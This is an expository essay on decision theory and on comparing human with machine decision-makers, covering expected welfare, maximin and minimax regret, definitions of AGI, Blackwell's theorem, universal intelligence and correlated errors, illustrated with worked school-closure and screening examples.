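# Artificial general intelligence and the comparison of human with machine decision-making

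## The parts of a decision, and what general intelligence in a machine means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in detail, and a system can meet one but fall far short of another. One question is whether such a machine exists or could exist. Another is what it would mean for a person or a machine to make the better decision when both face the same choice. Computer scientists, statisticians, economists and psychologists have each worked on parts of this second question, often using the same words in different senses.

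Claims that machines outperform people used to concern single tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites a program for the board game Go from 2017 and a poker player from 2019, both of which researchers called "superhuman". Attention has since moved to systems that would outperform people across a vast range of tasks and settings, which makes the comparison harder. A game of Go ends with a winner, but officials who close a city's schools during an epidemic never find out what would have happened had the schools stayed open, and residents may disagree about which result they would have preferred. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can show exactly where two decision-makers differ.

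### Actions, states and welfare

Decision theorists describe a decision with three objects. The choice set, C, contains the actions open to the decision-maker. The state space, S, contains the states of nature, which are all the ways the world might be that the decision-maker treats as possible. One of them is the true state, but the decision-maker does not know which. The welfare function, w, gives a value w(c, s) to each action c in each state s. Someone who knew the true state would take the action with the highest value in that state.

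Suppose a city faces an outbreak of a new respiratory disease, which will turn out either mild or severe. The city can keep its schools open, close them, or close them partly, say by teaching the older children at home. After some argument its council has settled how to weigh lost schooling, parents' lost work and illness against one another, and has put the result on a single scale:

| Action | Outbreak is mild | Outbreak is severe |
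|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 10 | 0 |
| Close schools | 4 | 5 |
| Close schools partly | 8 | 3 |

Before choosing, the council should rule out any action that is weakly dominated. Action d weakly dominates action c if w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) in every state and w(d, s) > w(c, s) in at least one. Suppose someone proposes closing the public libraries along with the schools, and that this is worth 3 if the outbreak is mild and 5 if it is severe. Closing the schools alone is worth 4 and 5, so the council can drop the library proposal without knowing anything about the disease. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers that dominated actions should be eliminated, provided that finding them takes no resources. None of the three actions in the table dominates another, since opening is best in a mild outbreak, closing is best in a severe one, and partial closure beats closing in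 a mild outbreak and opening in a severe one.

The state space matters as much as the values because someone has to define it before any calculation can start. Dominitz and Manski describe uncertainty about the state in terms of "known unknowns", meaning that the decision-maker has a list of possible states but doesn't know which is true. If the council's advisers were certain that the outbreak could only be mild, the list would have one entry, and opening, at 10, would dominate partial closure at 8 and full closure at 4.

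### Three ways to choose

After eliminating the dominated actions, the decision-maker needs a rule for comparing actions that do well in different states. Theorists have proposed several, and most of the discussion concerns three of them.

A decision-maker who maximises expected welfare attaches a probability π(s) to each state, averages each action's values with those probabilities as weights, and takes the action with the highest average:

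choose the c in C that maximises Σ π(s) · w(c, s), summing over all s in S.

(Where the states form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.) The probabilities are subjective, meaning they express the decision-maker's own degree of belief, and theorists call the approach Bayesian. If the council believes there is an 80% chance of a mild outbreak, opening is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, closing is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2, and partial closure is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7, so the council keeps the schools open. With these values, opening has the highest average only when the chance of a mild outbreak exceeds 60%. Partial closure is best between one third and 60%, and full closure is best below one third.

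In the first week of a new disease, there may be no credible basis for 80% or any other probability. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning that a decision-maker can list the possible states but cannot credibly attach probabilities to them. This sense of the word comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, and others call the same condition deep uncertainty or Knightian uncertainty. The two remaining rules do not use probabilities.

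The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maximin criterion, under which the decision-maker looks up the worst result each action could have and takes the action whose worst result is best:

choose the c in C that maximises [the minimum over s in S of w(c, s)].

The worst result is 0 for opening the schools, 3 for partial closure and 4 for closing them, so a council that follows maximin closes them. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected that the rule is too pessimistic, and the example supports his objection. If open schools in a mild outbreak were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the council would still close them, because a maximin choice depends only on the worst cases.

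Savage's alternative starts from regret, the amount by which an action falls short of the best available action in a given state. The decision-maker finds each action's largest regret and takes the action for which that figure is smallest, hence the name minimax regret:

choose the c in C that minimises [the maximum over s in S of (the best w(d, s) available in state s, over all d in C, minus w(c, s))].

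In a mild outbreak the best the city can do is 10, and in a severe one 5. Subtracting the values in the first table from those two figures gives the regrets:

| Action | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Close schools | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Close schools partly | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A council that follows minimax regret partly closes the schools. Manski has long argued for this criterion on the ground that the largest regret measures how far from the best possible choice an action can leave the decision-maker. But the criterion has its own drawback, which is that adding an option can change the council's choice even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose the city could also seal off the worst-hit districts, an option worth 0 in a mild outbreak and 10 in a severe one. The best result in a severe outbreak is now 10, and the largest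 regrets become 10 for opening, 7 for partial closure, 6 for full closure and 10 for sealing off districts. The council therefore switches from partial to full closure. The new option does not change the choice under the other two rules here. A council that maximises expected welfare at 80% still opens the schools, and one that follows maximin still closes them.

So the same city, with the same values and the same two possible outbreaks, can defend any of the three actions. The statistician Thomas Ferguson wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting", because the best action usually differs from state to state. Dominitz and Manski add that decision theory gives no basis for calling one of the three criteria more intelligent than the others. This is as true for a machine as for a person. A computer can work through far larger tables than a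 council can, and without mistakes, but faster arithmetic does not determine whether it should average, guard against the worst or limit regret.

Suppose the city's health officials recommend partial closure and an AI system recommends open schools. The disagreement alone does not show that either reasoned badly. They may be using different criteria, or one may think a mild outbreak less likely. They may also be considering different states. The officials might add a third state, an outbreak so bad that hospitals have no beds left, and value it at −20 with open schools, −10 with partial closure and 2 with full closure. Minimax regret would then favour full closure instead of partial closure, because the largest regret is 6 for full closure, 12 for partial closure and 22 for open schools. A critic can fault a decision-maker for choosing a dominated action, making an arithmetic error, or leaving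 out a state for which there is good evidence. Any other criticism is a disagreement about beliefs, values or attitudes to uncertainty.

### Three senses of "judgement"

People who compare humans with machines often say that machines will supply the calculation and humans the judgement. The meaning of this claim depends on who makes it, because psychologists and economists use "judgement" for different parts of a decision.

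Many psychologists use "judgement" to mean a person's estimate of something he or she does not know. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), a review of this literature, cites a definition by Baruch Fischhoff and Stephen Broomell that splits decision-making into three parts: judgement, which is the prediction of outcomes; preference, which is how people weigh those outcomes; and choice, which combines the two. In the school example, judgement in this sense produces the 80%. The paper also cites Eberhard's point that somebody who judges assesses the options without having to act, whereas somebody who decides gives up the other options and bears the consequences.

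The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on judgement and choice, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that judgement is measurement with the human mind as the instrument. Like any measurement, he said, it can err through bias (a consistent lean in one direction) or noise (scatter). Noise can change a decision. If three epidemiologists assess the same disease and put the chance of a mild outbreak at 55%, 70% and 90%, a council that maximises expected welfare will partly close the schools if it relies on the lowest estimate, and keep them open if it relies on either of the others.

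Economists who write about AI tend to use "judgment" for the other half of the decision, which is valuing the outcomes. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) model someone choosing between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state, and they call the process of working out the payoffs "judgment". In a later article for a general audience, *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), they use decision theory to distinguish prediction, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, from judgment, which assigns values to consequences. In the school example, the 80% comes from prediction and the values of 10, 4 and 8 come from judgment. Changing the values can change the best action, just as changing the probability can. At an 80% chance of a mild outbreak, closing the schools has the highest expected welfare if its value in a severe outbreak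 is above 24 rather than 5. An economist and an epidemiologist who agree on every fact about the disease could therefore still recommend opposite actions.

Fischhoff and Broomell use "judgement" to mean prediction, so in their vocabulary an economist's claim that AI takes over prediction and leaves judgement to people is nearly contradictory. I will therefore use separate names for the two economic senses of the word. Payoff judgement is knowing what each outcome is worth, and so which action suits a given situation. Opportunity judgement is recognising that there is something worth deciding or improving. In the city, an official exercises opportunity judgement by seeing that the outbreak has raised the question of closing schools before anyone has drawn up a table, or by thinking of partial closure when everyone else is arguing about open or shut.

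That leaves judgement without an adjective for the everyday sense, the overall ability to decide well. This sense can be loose. *Built for broad benefit*, a statement by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, lists "setting direction, making tradeoffs, applying judgment" as part of the human role as AI improves, and then adds values, taste, care and responsibility. Judgement here cannot simply mean payoff judgement, since tradeoffs and values are listed separately, and nothing suggests that it means forecasting. A reader who wants to test such a statement has to decide first which ability it concerns, because evidence that machines forecast well counts against human superiority in the psychologists' sense but has almost no bearing on who should fill in the table.

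### From Simon's forecast to the term "AGI"

People expected machines to match humans at every kind of work before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. Herbert Simon, who later won the Turing Award for his research on artificial intelligence and the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Others in the field were also optimistic. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, collected early predictions, including a 1957 talk in which Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. It also reports one explanation for this optimism, that researchers expected to find out how the human mind works within years.

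The twenty years ended in 1980 without any such machine. In the less often quoted second half of his forecast, which Dominitz and Manski reprint, Simon predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that call for flexible handling of the rougher parts of the environment: some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unprogrammed problem-solving, and face-to-face services. (A producer has a comparative advantage in something when he or she can supply it more cheaply than others, counting the value of the best alternative use of the producer's time.) Simon was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do. Only some of today's definitions of AGI keep this distinction clear.

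According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was unaware of Gubrud's paper when he coined the term again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Neither use of the term settled which humans a machine has to match, or on which tasks. Later authors have answered in at least four ways.

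### What counts as AGI, and compared with whom

Some definitions of AGI require a broad range of cognitive skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires that an AI "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of skills comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The list has ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and auditory processing. Each is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a system counts as AGI at 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. OpenAI has since released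 stronger models, so the 57% does not describe its models as of late 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a single educated person, not with the pooled knowledge of all educated people. They describe this as measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Speed on simple tasks is one of the ten domains, but the cost of running the system does not affect the score. The 100% threshold makes the test unusually strict because strength in nine domains cannot make up for failure in the tenth. A system that surpassed every living mathematician but could form no lasting memories would score at most 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, credits this one with a precisely specified human reference class but finds a gap elsewhere. The definition leaves open whether a system must act on its own initiative or need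 only perform when prompted.

Burnell and colleagues, who work or worked at Google DeepMind, propose a similar exercise that compares AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least upper secondary education. They would give both groups the same tasks under the same conditions and report what share of the people each system beats on each of ten faculties. They single out two profiles, one above the sample's median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. They also recommend measuring response speed, but separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

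Even the first profile is more demanding than "as good as the median person" suggests. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half.

Another objection to definitions of this kind is that people are a poor model of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated-adult standard, arguing that human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way". For a similar reason, it rejects the wording of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who speaks of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Its preferred measure is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Legg and Marcus Hutter also defined intelligence without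 reference to humans, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The objection has force if the aim is to understand intelligence itself. It has much less if the aim is to find out whether a machine could take over decisions that people now make, because the human range of tasks is then the relevant one, even if it seems narrow.

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems into levels of performance instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A system can advance through these levels on one narrow task, as AlphaFold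 did when it predicted the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, or over a wide range of non-physical tasks, which makes it general. In September 2023 the group rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. They thought "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI.

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a Competent system has to translate as well as the median translator and draft contracts as well as the median contract lawyer. No single person can do all such things at that level, but the system has to do so only for "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify the proportion, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also ask whether the people used for comparison should have tools. They suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids,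 because that is who would otherwise be driving. Neither cost nor actual use affects the rating, so a system that could do the work counts even if law or public opinion prevents its use.

OpenAI's definition, which has the most commercial weight behind it, refers to work instead of skills. Its 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans, so the phrase could mean the average worker, the people who hold each job, or the best of them. Morris and colleagues judged that the definition fits "Exceptional AGI", the 99th-percentile level on their ladder, better than any lower level. The definition does not mention cost either. Read literally, it would include a system that did a job better than people but cost a hundred times their wage, though many readers will take "outperform" to include price.

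Morris and colleagues also object to this wording because some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value, and because defining AGI by economic value can make deployment seem necessary when capability is what matters. The Charter's definition can also disagree with the breadth definitions. A system that did most paid work better than professionals but could not retain new experiences might satisfy the Charter but would fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI has become less specific about what AGI means. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), its chief executive restated the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity but did not define AGI.

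*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a stricter definition, on which AGI arrives when an AI performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". This standard is far above that of a well-educated adult, so two people who give different dates for AGI may still agree on how fast the technology is advancing.

The economist Pascual Restrepo defines AGI by what is feasible, so that he can use the definition in a model of growth and wages. In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, AGI "makes it feasible to perform all economically valuable work using compute", where compute means the computing resources that run AI systems. More exactly, AGI has arrived when, for every kind of work, a finite amount of compute can replicate a unit of what a person does. This definition is wider than the others in that it includes physical work, with computers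 controlling the machinery. It also includes work that involves social interaction. If patients value a human therapist's warmth, Restrepo takes this to mean that a machine would need more compute to do equally well, and he expects that some amount would be enough. Readers who think that part of a therapist's worth lies in being human, whatever the quality of the treatment, will reject that assumption.

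Restrepo compares the machine with whoever now does the work, without specifying a percentile. His definition requires only that the machine's cost be finite. If the compute for an hour of teaching cost $500 and a teacher cost $40, teaching would meet Restrepo's condition, but no school would switch. Restrepo himself distinguishes what is feasible from what is realised, and in his account relative costs determine which tasks people keep. Simon made much the same distinction in 1960, when he predicted that machines would be able to do any human work and, in the next sentence, listed the jobs he expected people to keep doing.

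## When one decision-maker is better than another

The statement that a machine decides better than a person can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the machine makes fewer errors. A stronger claim is that its errors do less harm in one particular decision. The strongest is that, in any decision, people would do at least as well with the machine's answers as with a person's.

### Counting errors and pricing them

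A clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. A doctor and a machine each examine everyone and either flag a person for treatment or clear them. The doctor catches 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy. The machine catches 60% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. For comparison, the table adds two policies that involve no examination.

| | Ill people missed | False alarms | Total errors | Loss if a miss costs 10 false alarms |
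|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10 | 180 | 190 | 280 |
| Machine | 40 | 45 | 85 | 445 |
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The machine makes fewer than half as many errors as the doctor. But flagging nobody would also result in fewer errors than the doctor makes, 100 against 190. Counting errors gives an untreated illness the same weight as an unnecessary treatment, though few patients would consider them equally bad.

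Statisticians usually assign a loss to each kind of error, which is the welfare function of the previous section with its sign reversed. If a miss is as bad as k false alarms, the doctor's loss is 10k + 180 and the machine's is 40k + 45. These are equal at k = 4.5, so the machine is the better choice when k is lower and the doctor when it is higher. At k = 10, for example, the doctor's loss is 280 and the machine's is 445.

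Real decision-makers may well use a weight above 4.5. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. They estimated that the average radiologist acted as if a missed case of pneumonia was 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with weights ranging from 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.91 at the 90th. A clinic that used any of these weights in the invented example would choose the doctor. However, the estimates describe how radiologists act, and patients might want other weights.

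The ranking also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 people are ill. With the same error rates, the doctor misses 1 person and raises 198 false alarms, while the machine misses 4 and raises about 50. At k = 10 the doctor's loss is 208 and the machine's about 90. The doctor's loss is lower only if a miss counts for more than 49.5 false alarms. Moving the machine from a specialist ward to general screening can therefore reverse the ranking even if the error rates stay the same.

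### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell, a statistician then at Howard University, worked out when one source of information can be ranked above another whatever the losses from errors and however common the disease. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats any source of information, such as a blood test or a doctor's opinion, as an "experiment", meaning a list of how likely each report is in each state of nature. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, anyone who uses the first can achieve any expected losses that the second makes possible.

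Checking every decision problem is impossible, but the theorem gives a simple condition to check instead. Source A is more informative than source B exactly when B is a garbled version of A, meaning that someone who sees only A's reports could imitate B by adding random noise, with odds that depend on the report but not on the true state. If I can produce B's reports from A's, I can copy any strategy that relies on B, so having A can never leave me worse off than having B. The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for two states, others extended it, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a remaining restriction to finitely many outcomes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a geometric proof. If B is not a garbling of A, then some result achievable with B lies outside the set of results achievable with A. A plane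 separates that result from the set, and the plane's coefficients define a decision problem in which B does strictly better.

Blackwell showed that the ranking, where it exists, is the same whether decision-makers average their losses over the states or consider only the worst state. People who disagree about which of these two criteria to use can therefore still agree on the ranking.

For two states and a yes-or-no report, his condition comes down to two numbers per source, the probability of illness after a flag and the probability after a clearance. Of the 270 people the doctor flags, 90 are ill, or 33%. Of the 730 the doctor clears, 10 are ill, or 1.4%. The machine's figures are 57% after a flag (60 of 105) and 4.5% after a clearance (40 of 895). A source is more informative if its range contains the other's. The doctor's range, 1.4% to 33%, does not contain the machine's, 4.5% to 57%,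 and the machine's does not contain the doctor's. (Blackwell computes the figures as if illness and health were equally likely, which gives 11% to 82% for the doctor and 30% to 92% for the machine. The verdict is the same for any starting probability.)

The garbling condition fails too, because imitating either one from the other's reports would require impossible percentages. To imitate the machine using only the doctor's reports, someone would have to flag −11% of the people the doctor cleared. To imitate the doctor using only the machine's reports, they would have to flag 141% of the people the machine flagged.

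So each must be the better source for some decisions. Suppose a risky operation is worthwhile only for patients who are more than 50% likely to be ill. The doctor's flag raises the probability only to 33%, so a surgeon relying on the doctor would never operate, whereas the machine's flag does justify operating. Suppose instead that a clinic will send people home without a follow-up test only if they are less than 3% likely to be ill. Only the doctor's clearance meets that standard.

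Most pairs of decision-makers cannot be ranked as simply better or worse. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* uses Blackwell's ordering to define a radiologist's skill, and Chan and colleagues point out that this ordering does not rank every pair, for instance when one radiologist is relatively more accurate on sick patients and another on healthy ones. Some pairs can still be ranked. If two radiologists see similar patients, and one diagnoses pneumonia more often but also misses more cases, that radiologist must be less skilled, because greater caution alone would reduce the misses. In their data, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often tended to miss more of it.

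Rankings become rarer still with more than two states. Suppose one test flags 0% of healthy people, 50% of the mildly ill and 100% of the severely ill, and a nearly useless one flags 49%, 50% and 52%. Blackwell used an example of this form to show that even here the good test is not more informative than the poor one. The good test is equally likely to flag a mildly ill patient and one who has an even chance of being healthy or severely ill, so it can't help anyone tell those two cases apart. The poor test helps very slightly, because its flag rates in the two cases are 50% and 50.5%.

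Economists have therefore looked for rankings that need to hold only for some decision-makers. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, characterise when a source with two possible reports is better for a restricted class of decision problems. This class includes monotone problems, roughly those in which stronger evidence always pushes the choice the same way. Similarly, in a clinic, if everyone agrees that 10% of the people screened are ill and that a miss is at least 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, they can all agree that the doctor's reports are at least as useful as the machine's for this screening.

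### Moving the threshold

Many machines produce a score rather than a yes or a no, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A clinic that considers a miss k times as bad should flag anyone whose probability of illness exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad. A machine tuned to make as few errors as possible uses the 50% threshold, even if the clinic considers one error worse than the other.

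A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ill people caught against the share of healthy people flagged as the threshold for flagging changes. Chan and colleagues treat it as a production frontier, where a decision-maker's skill determines the curve and their preferences determine the point on it. They also show that forcing radiologists to diagnose at the same rate can make patients worse off, because if missing a case is worse than a false alarm, a radiologist with noisier information may be right to flag more patients than a better-informed colleague.

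We can infer little about the machine's curve from one threshold, at which it flags 60% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. Suppose a higher score always means a higher probability of illness, and the clinic lowers the threshold until the machine catches 90% of the ill, as the doctor does. At best, the machine would catch another 12% of the ill for each additional 1% of the healthy it flagged, as it had so far, and would flag 7.5% of the healthy in total. At worst, scores below the old threshold would not help separate the ill from the healthy. The clinic would then have to flag three quarters of the remaining people at random, bringing the total to 76% of the healthy. The doctor flags 20% of the healthy, so the machine could be better or worse than the doctor at the new threshold.

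If the machine's false-alarm rate were 15%, it would miss 10 people and raise 135 false alarms. With k = 10, which counts each missed person as 10 false alarms, its loss would be 235 against the doctor's 280, and its score would be more informative than the doctor's yes or no in Blackwell's sense. If the rate were 30%, the loss at that setting would be 370 and Blackwell's ordering would rank neither above the other. Doctors can also report whether they are nearly certain or merely suspicious, so a fair test lets them do so. Blackwell showed in 1953 that with two states the comparison reduces to the two kinds of error. It is therefore enough to compare the full curves of missed cases against false alarms, and if the curves cross, neither decision-maker ranks above the other.

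### All fields at once

A claim about AGI covers many fields, so it needs some way to combine them. The most ambitious proposal is the formula that Legg and Hutter built on their definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent π, which may be a person or a machine, takes actions in an environment μ and receives observations and rewards in return. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its universal intelligence is

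Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summing over all computable environments μ.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Under this formula, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score, and suggested that a human might not score high compared with some learning algorithms.

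Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents that prefer the simpler explanation.

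Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious basis for believing simpler environments are more likely than complex ones. They argue that simplicity and complexity exist side by side, since particles combine into galaxies and people into firms and nations. They also note that the formula is an ordinary expected-welfare calculation that uses the algorithmic weights as subjective probabilities.

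The charge of vagueness is not literally true, since K(μ) is an exact number once someone has chosen the reference computer. Changing the computer changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but those bits are in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that a change of computer could alter the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference computers. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then proved that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a reference computer on which it scores almost the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the favoured behaviour and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A computer that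 can describe this environment in very few bits gives it nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter regard such computers as unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory account of which computers are natural, and they call the intelligence score "entirely subjective".

One partial answer to the complaint that nothing makes simple environments more likely is that the weights must add up to a finite total, so on any infinite list some finite group of environments must receive nearly all of the weight. This does not show which group it should be. Another answer is that preferring simple hypotheses is a good way to learn, and Dominitz and Manski themselves cite a defence of Occam's razor along these lines. But that defence explicitly does not assume that the truth is simple, so although it can justify how a learner chooses among hypotheses, it gives an examiner no reason to set mostly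 simple problems.

I think the objection succeeds for comparisons in human affairs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a paper on ways of ranking agents, notes that environments of complexity 100 or less determine almost all of the formula's score, although almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. On any ordinary reference computer, a program that short could not simulate anything like a hospital or an epidemic, so how an agent handles either would hardly affect its score.

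Dropping the weights does not help, because then almost no agent ranks above another. The book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an agent that is optimal under Legg and Hutter's weights, but whose car nobody would want to ride in because, unlike Google's driving system, the agent does not start with knowledge of roads. But Google's system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other.

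People who compare humans with machines care about a much shorter list of fields, but they still need weights. Suppose someone has managed to score a person and a machine from 0 to 100 in three fields:

| Field | Person | Machine | Share of all decisions | Share of what is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing insurance claims | 70 | 95 | 80% | 10% |
| Medical screening | 80 | 75 | 15% | 30% |
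| Emergency planning | 60 | 35 | 5% | 60% |

With equal weights, the person leads by 70 to 68. If each field is weighted by its number of decisions, the machine leads by 89 to 71. If each is weighted by what is at stake, the person leads by 67 to 53. All three averages measure "performance across domains". The choice of weights stops mattering only if the machine at least matches the person in every field, which is why definitions of AGI that require every faculty are clearer, and harder to meet, than those that require "most" work. The scores also depend on a judgment that a point in claims processing is equivalent to a point in emergency planning.

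### What the person knows and the machine does not

Ranking two decision-makers also leaves out what they could do together. A doctor may have seen a patient struggle to climb the stairs, which no scan records. The value of that observation is how much it lowers the expected loss of someone who already has the machine's report and uses both the observation and the report well.

Suppose that the doctor's and the machine's errors in the screening example are unrelated, given whether the person is ill. The 1,000 people then fall into four groups:

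| | Ill | Healthy | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 54 | 9 | 86% |
| Only the doctor flags | 36 | 171 | 17% |
| Only the machine flags | 6 | 36 | 14% |
| Neither flags | 4 | 684 | 0.6% |

If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the clinic should treat everyone whose risk is above 9%, which means anyone the doctor or the machine has flagged. This policy misses 4 people and raises 216 false alarms, for a loss of 256. The machine alone had a loss of 445, so adding the doctor's opinion reduces the loss by 189. The doctor alone had a loss of 280, so adding the machine reduces it by only 24. If the two errors were equally bad, the clinic should treat only the people both had flagged, for a loss of 55 against the machine's 85. The doctor's opinion would then reduce the loss by 30, because the value of information depends on the decision it is used for.

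The table also suggests a test for whether the doctor's opinion adds anything to the machine's result. Among the 895 people the machine cleared, 4.5% are ill. If the doctor's opinion added nothing, that rate would be the same among those the doctor flagged and those the doctor cleared. Instead, it is 17% among those flagged and 0.6% among those cleared. The test requires knowing who was ill, which clinics often never learn about the people they clear. The difference may arise because the doctor saw something that was not in the machine's data or because the doctor made better use of the same data. Only the first is private information, and a better model trained on the same records could remove the second advantage.

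Having both reports helps less if the doctor and the machine make the same mistakes. Suppose the doctor flags everyone the machine flags, plus some others. A clinic that counts a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm would then treat everyone the doctor flagged, for a loss of 280, and the machine's report would not help it. This is the least useful a pair of reports can be, because anyone who holds both can always use the better one for the decision at hand, provided they know which one that is. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) uses the term "Blackwell supremum" for the least informative source that is still at least as informative as each of several others, and here the overlapping reports together are that source.

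### One model making many decisions

Correlation also matters when a single system makes decisions for many people. Suppose 1,000 clinics each face the same difficult decision once a year, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. The average is 50 wrong decisions a year whether 1,000 doctors decide separately or one model decides for every clinic. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, the number rarely falls outside the range from 36 to 64. If the model gives every clinic the same answer, all 1,000 get it wrong in about one year out of 20, and none do in the other years.

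Between these extremes, if any two clinics' errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√( n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ),

where n is the number of clinics and p the chance of error. With these figures it is 7 when ρ is 0 and 218 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 is enough to raise it to 69.

If total harm is proportional to the number of errors, this makes no difference to the expected loss. But harm often grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose the health service can put right 100 mistakes a year, and any beyond that do lasting damage. The doctors almost never exceed 100. If the shared model has an error rate of only 2%, it makes 20 mistakes a year on average, against the doctors' 50, but it makes 1,000 in one year out of fifty and none in the others. Of those 1,000, 900 do lasting damage, which averages 18 a year. The model therefore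 does more lasting damage overall than the doctors, even though it is more accurate in every clinic.

Second opinions also lose their value when the doctors or models giving them make the same errors. If three doctors are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If copies of a model are wrong 20% of the time and always give the same answer, a majority vote is still wrong 20% of the time, however many copies vote. Real cases fall in between, because doctors who trained from the same textbooks share some mistakes, and a model may give different answers when clinics describe their patients differently. Shared errors are easier to correct once someone notices them, because a single correction to the model reaches all 1,000 clinics, whereas somebody has to find and correct the doctors' mistakes one at a time.

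## Decisions with missing evidence

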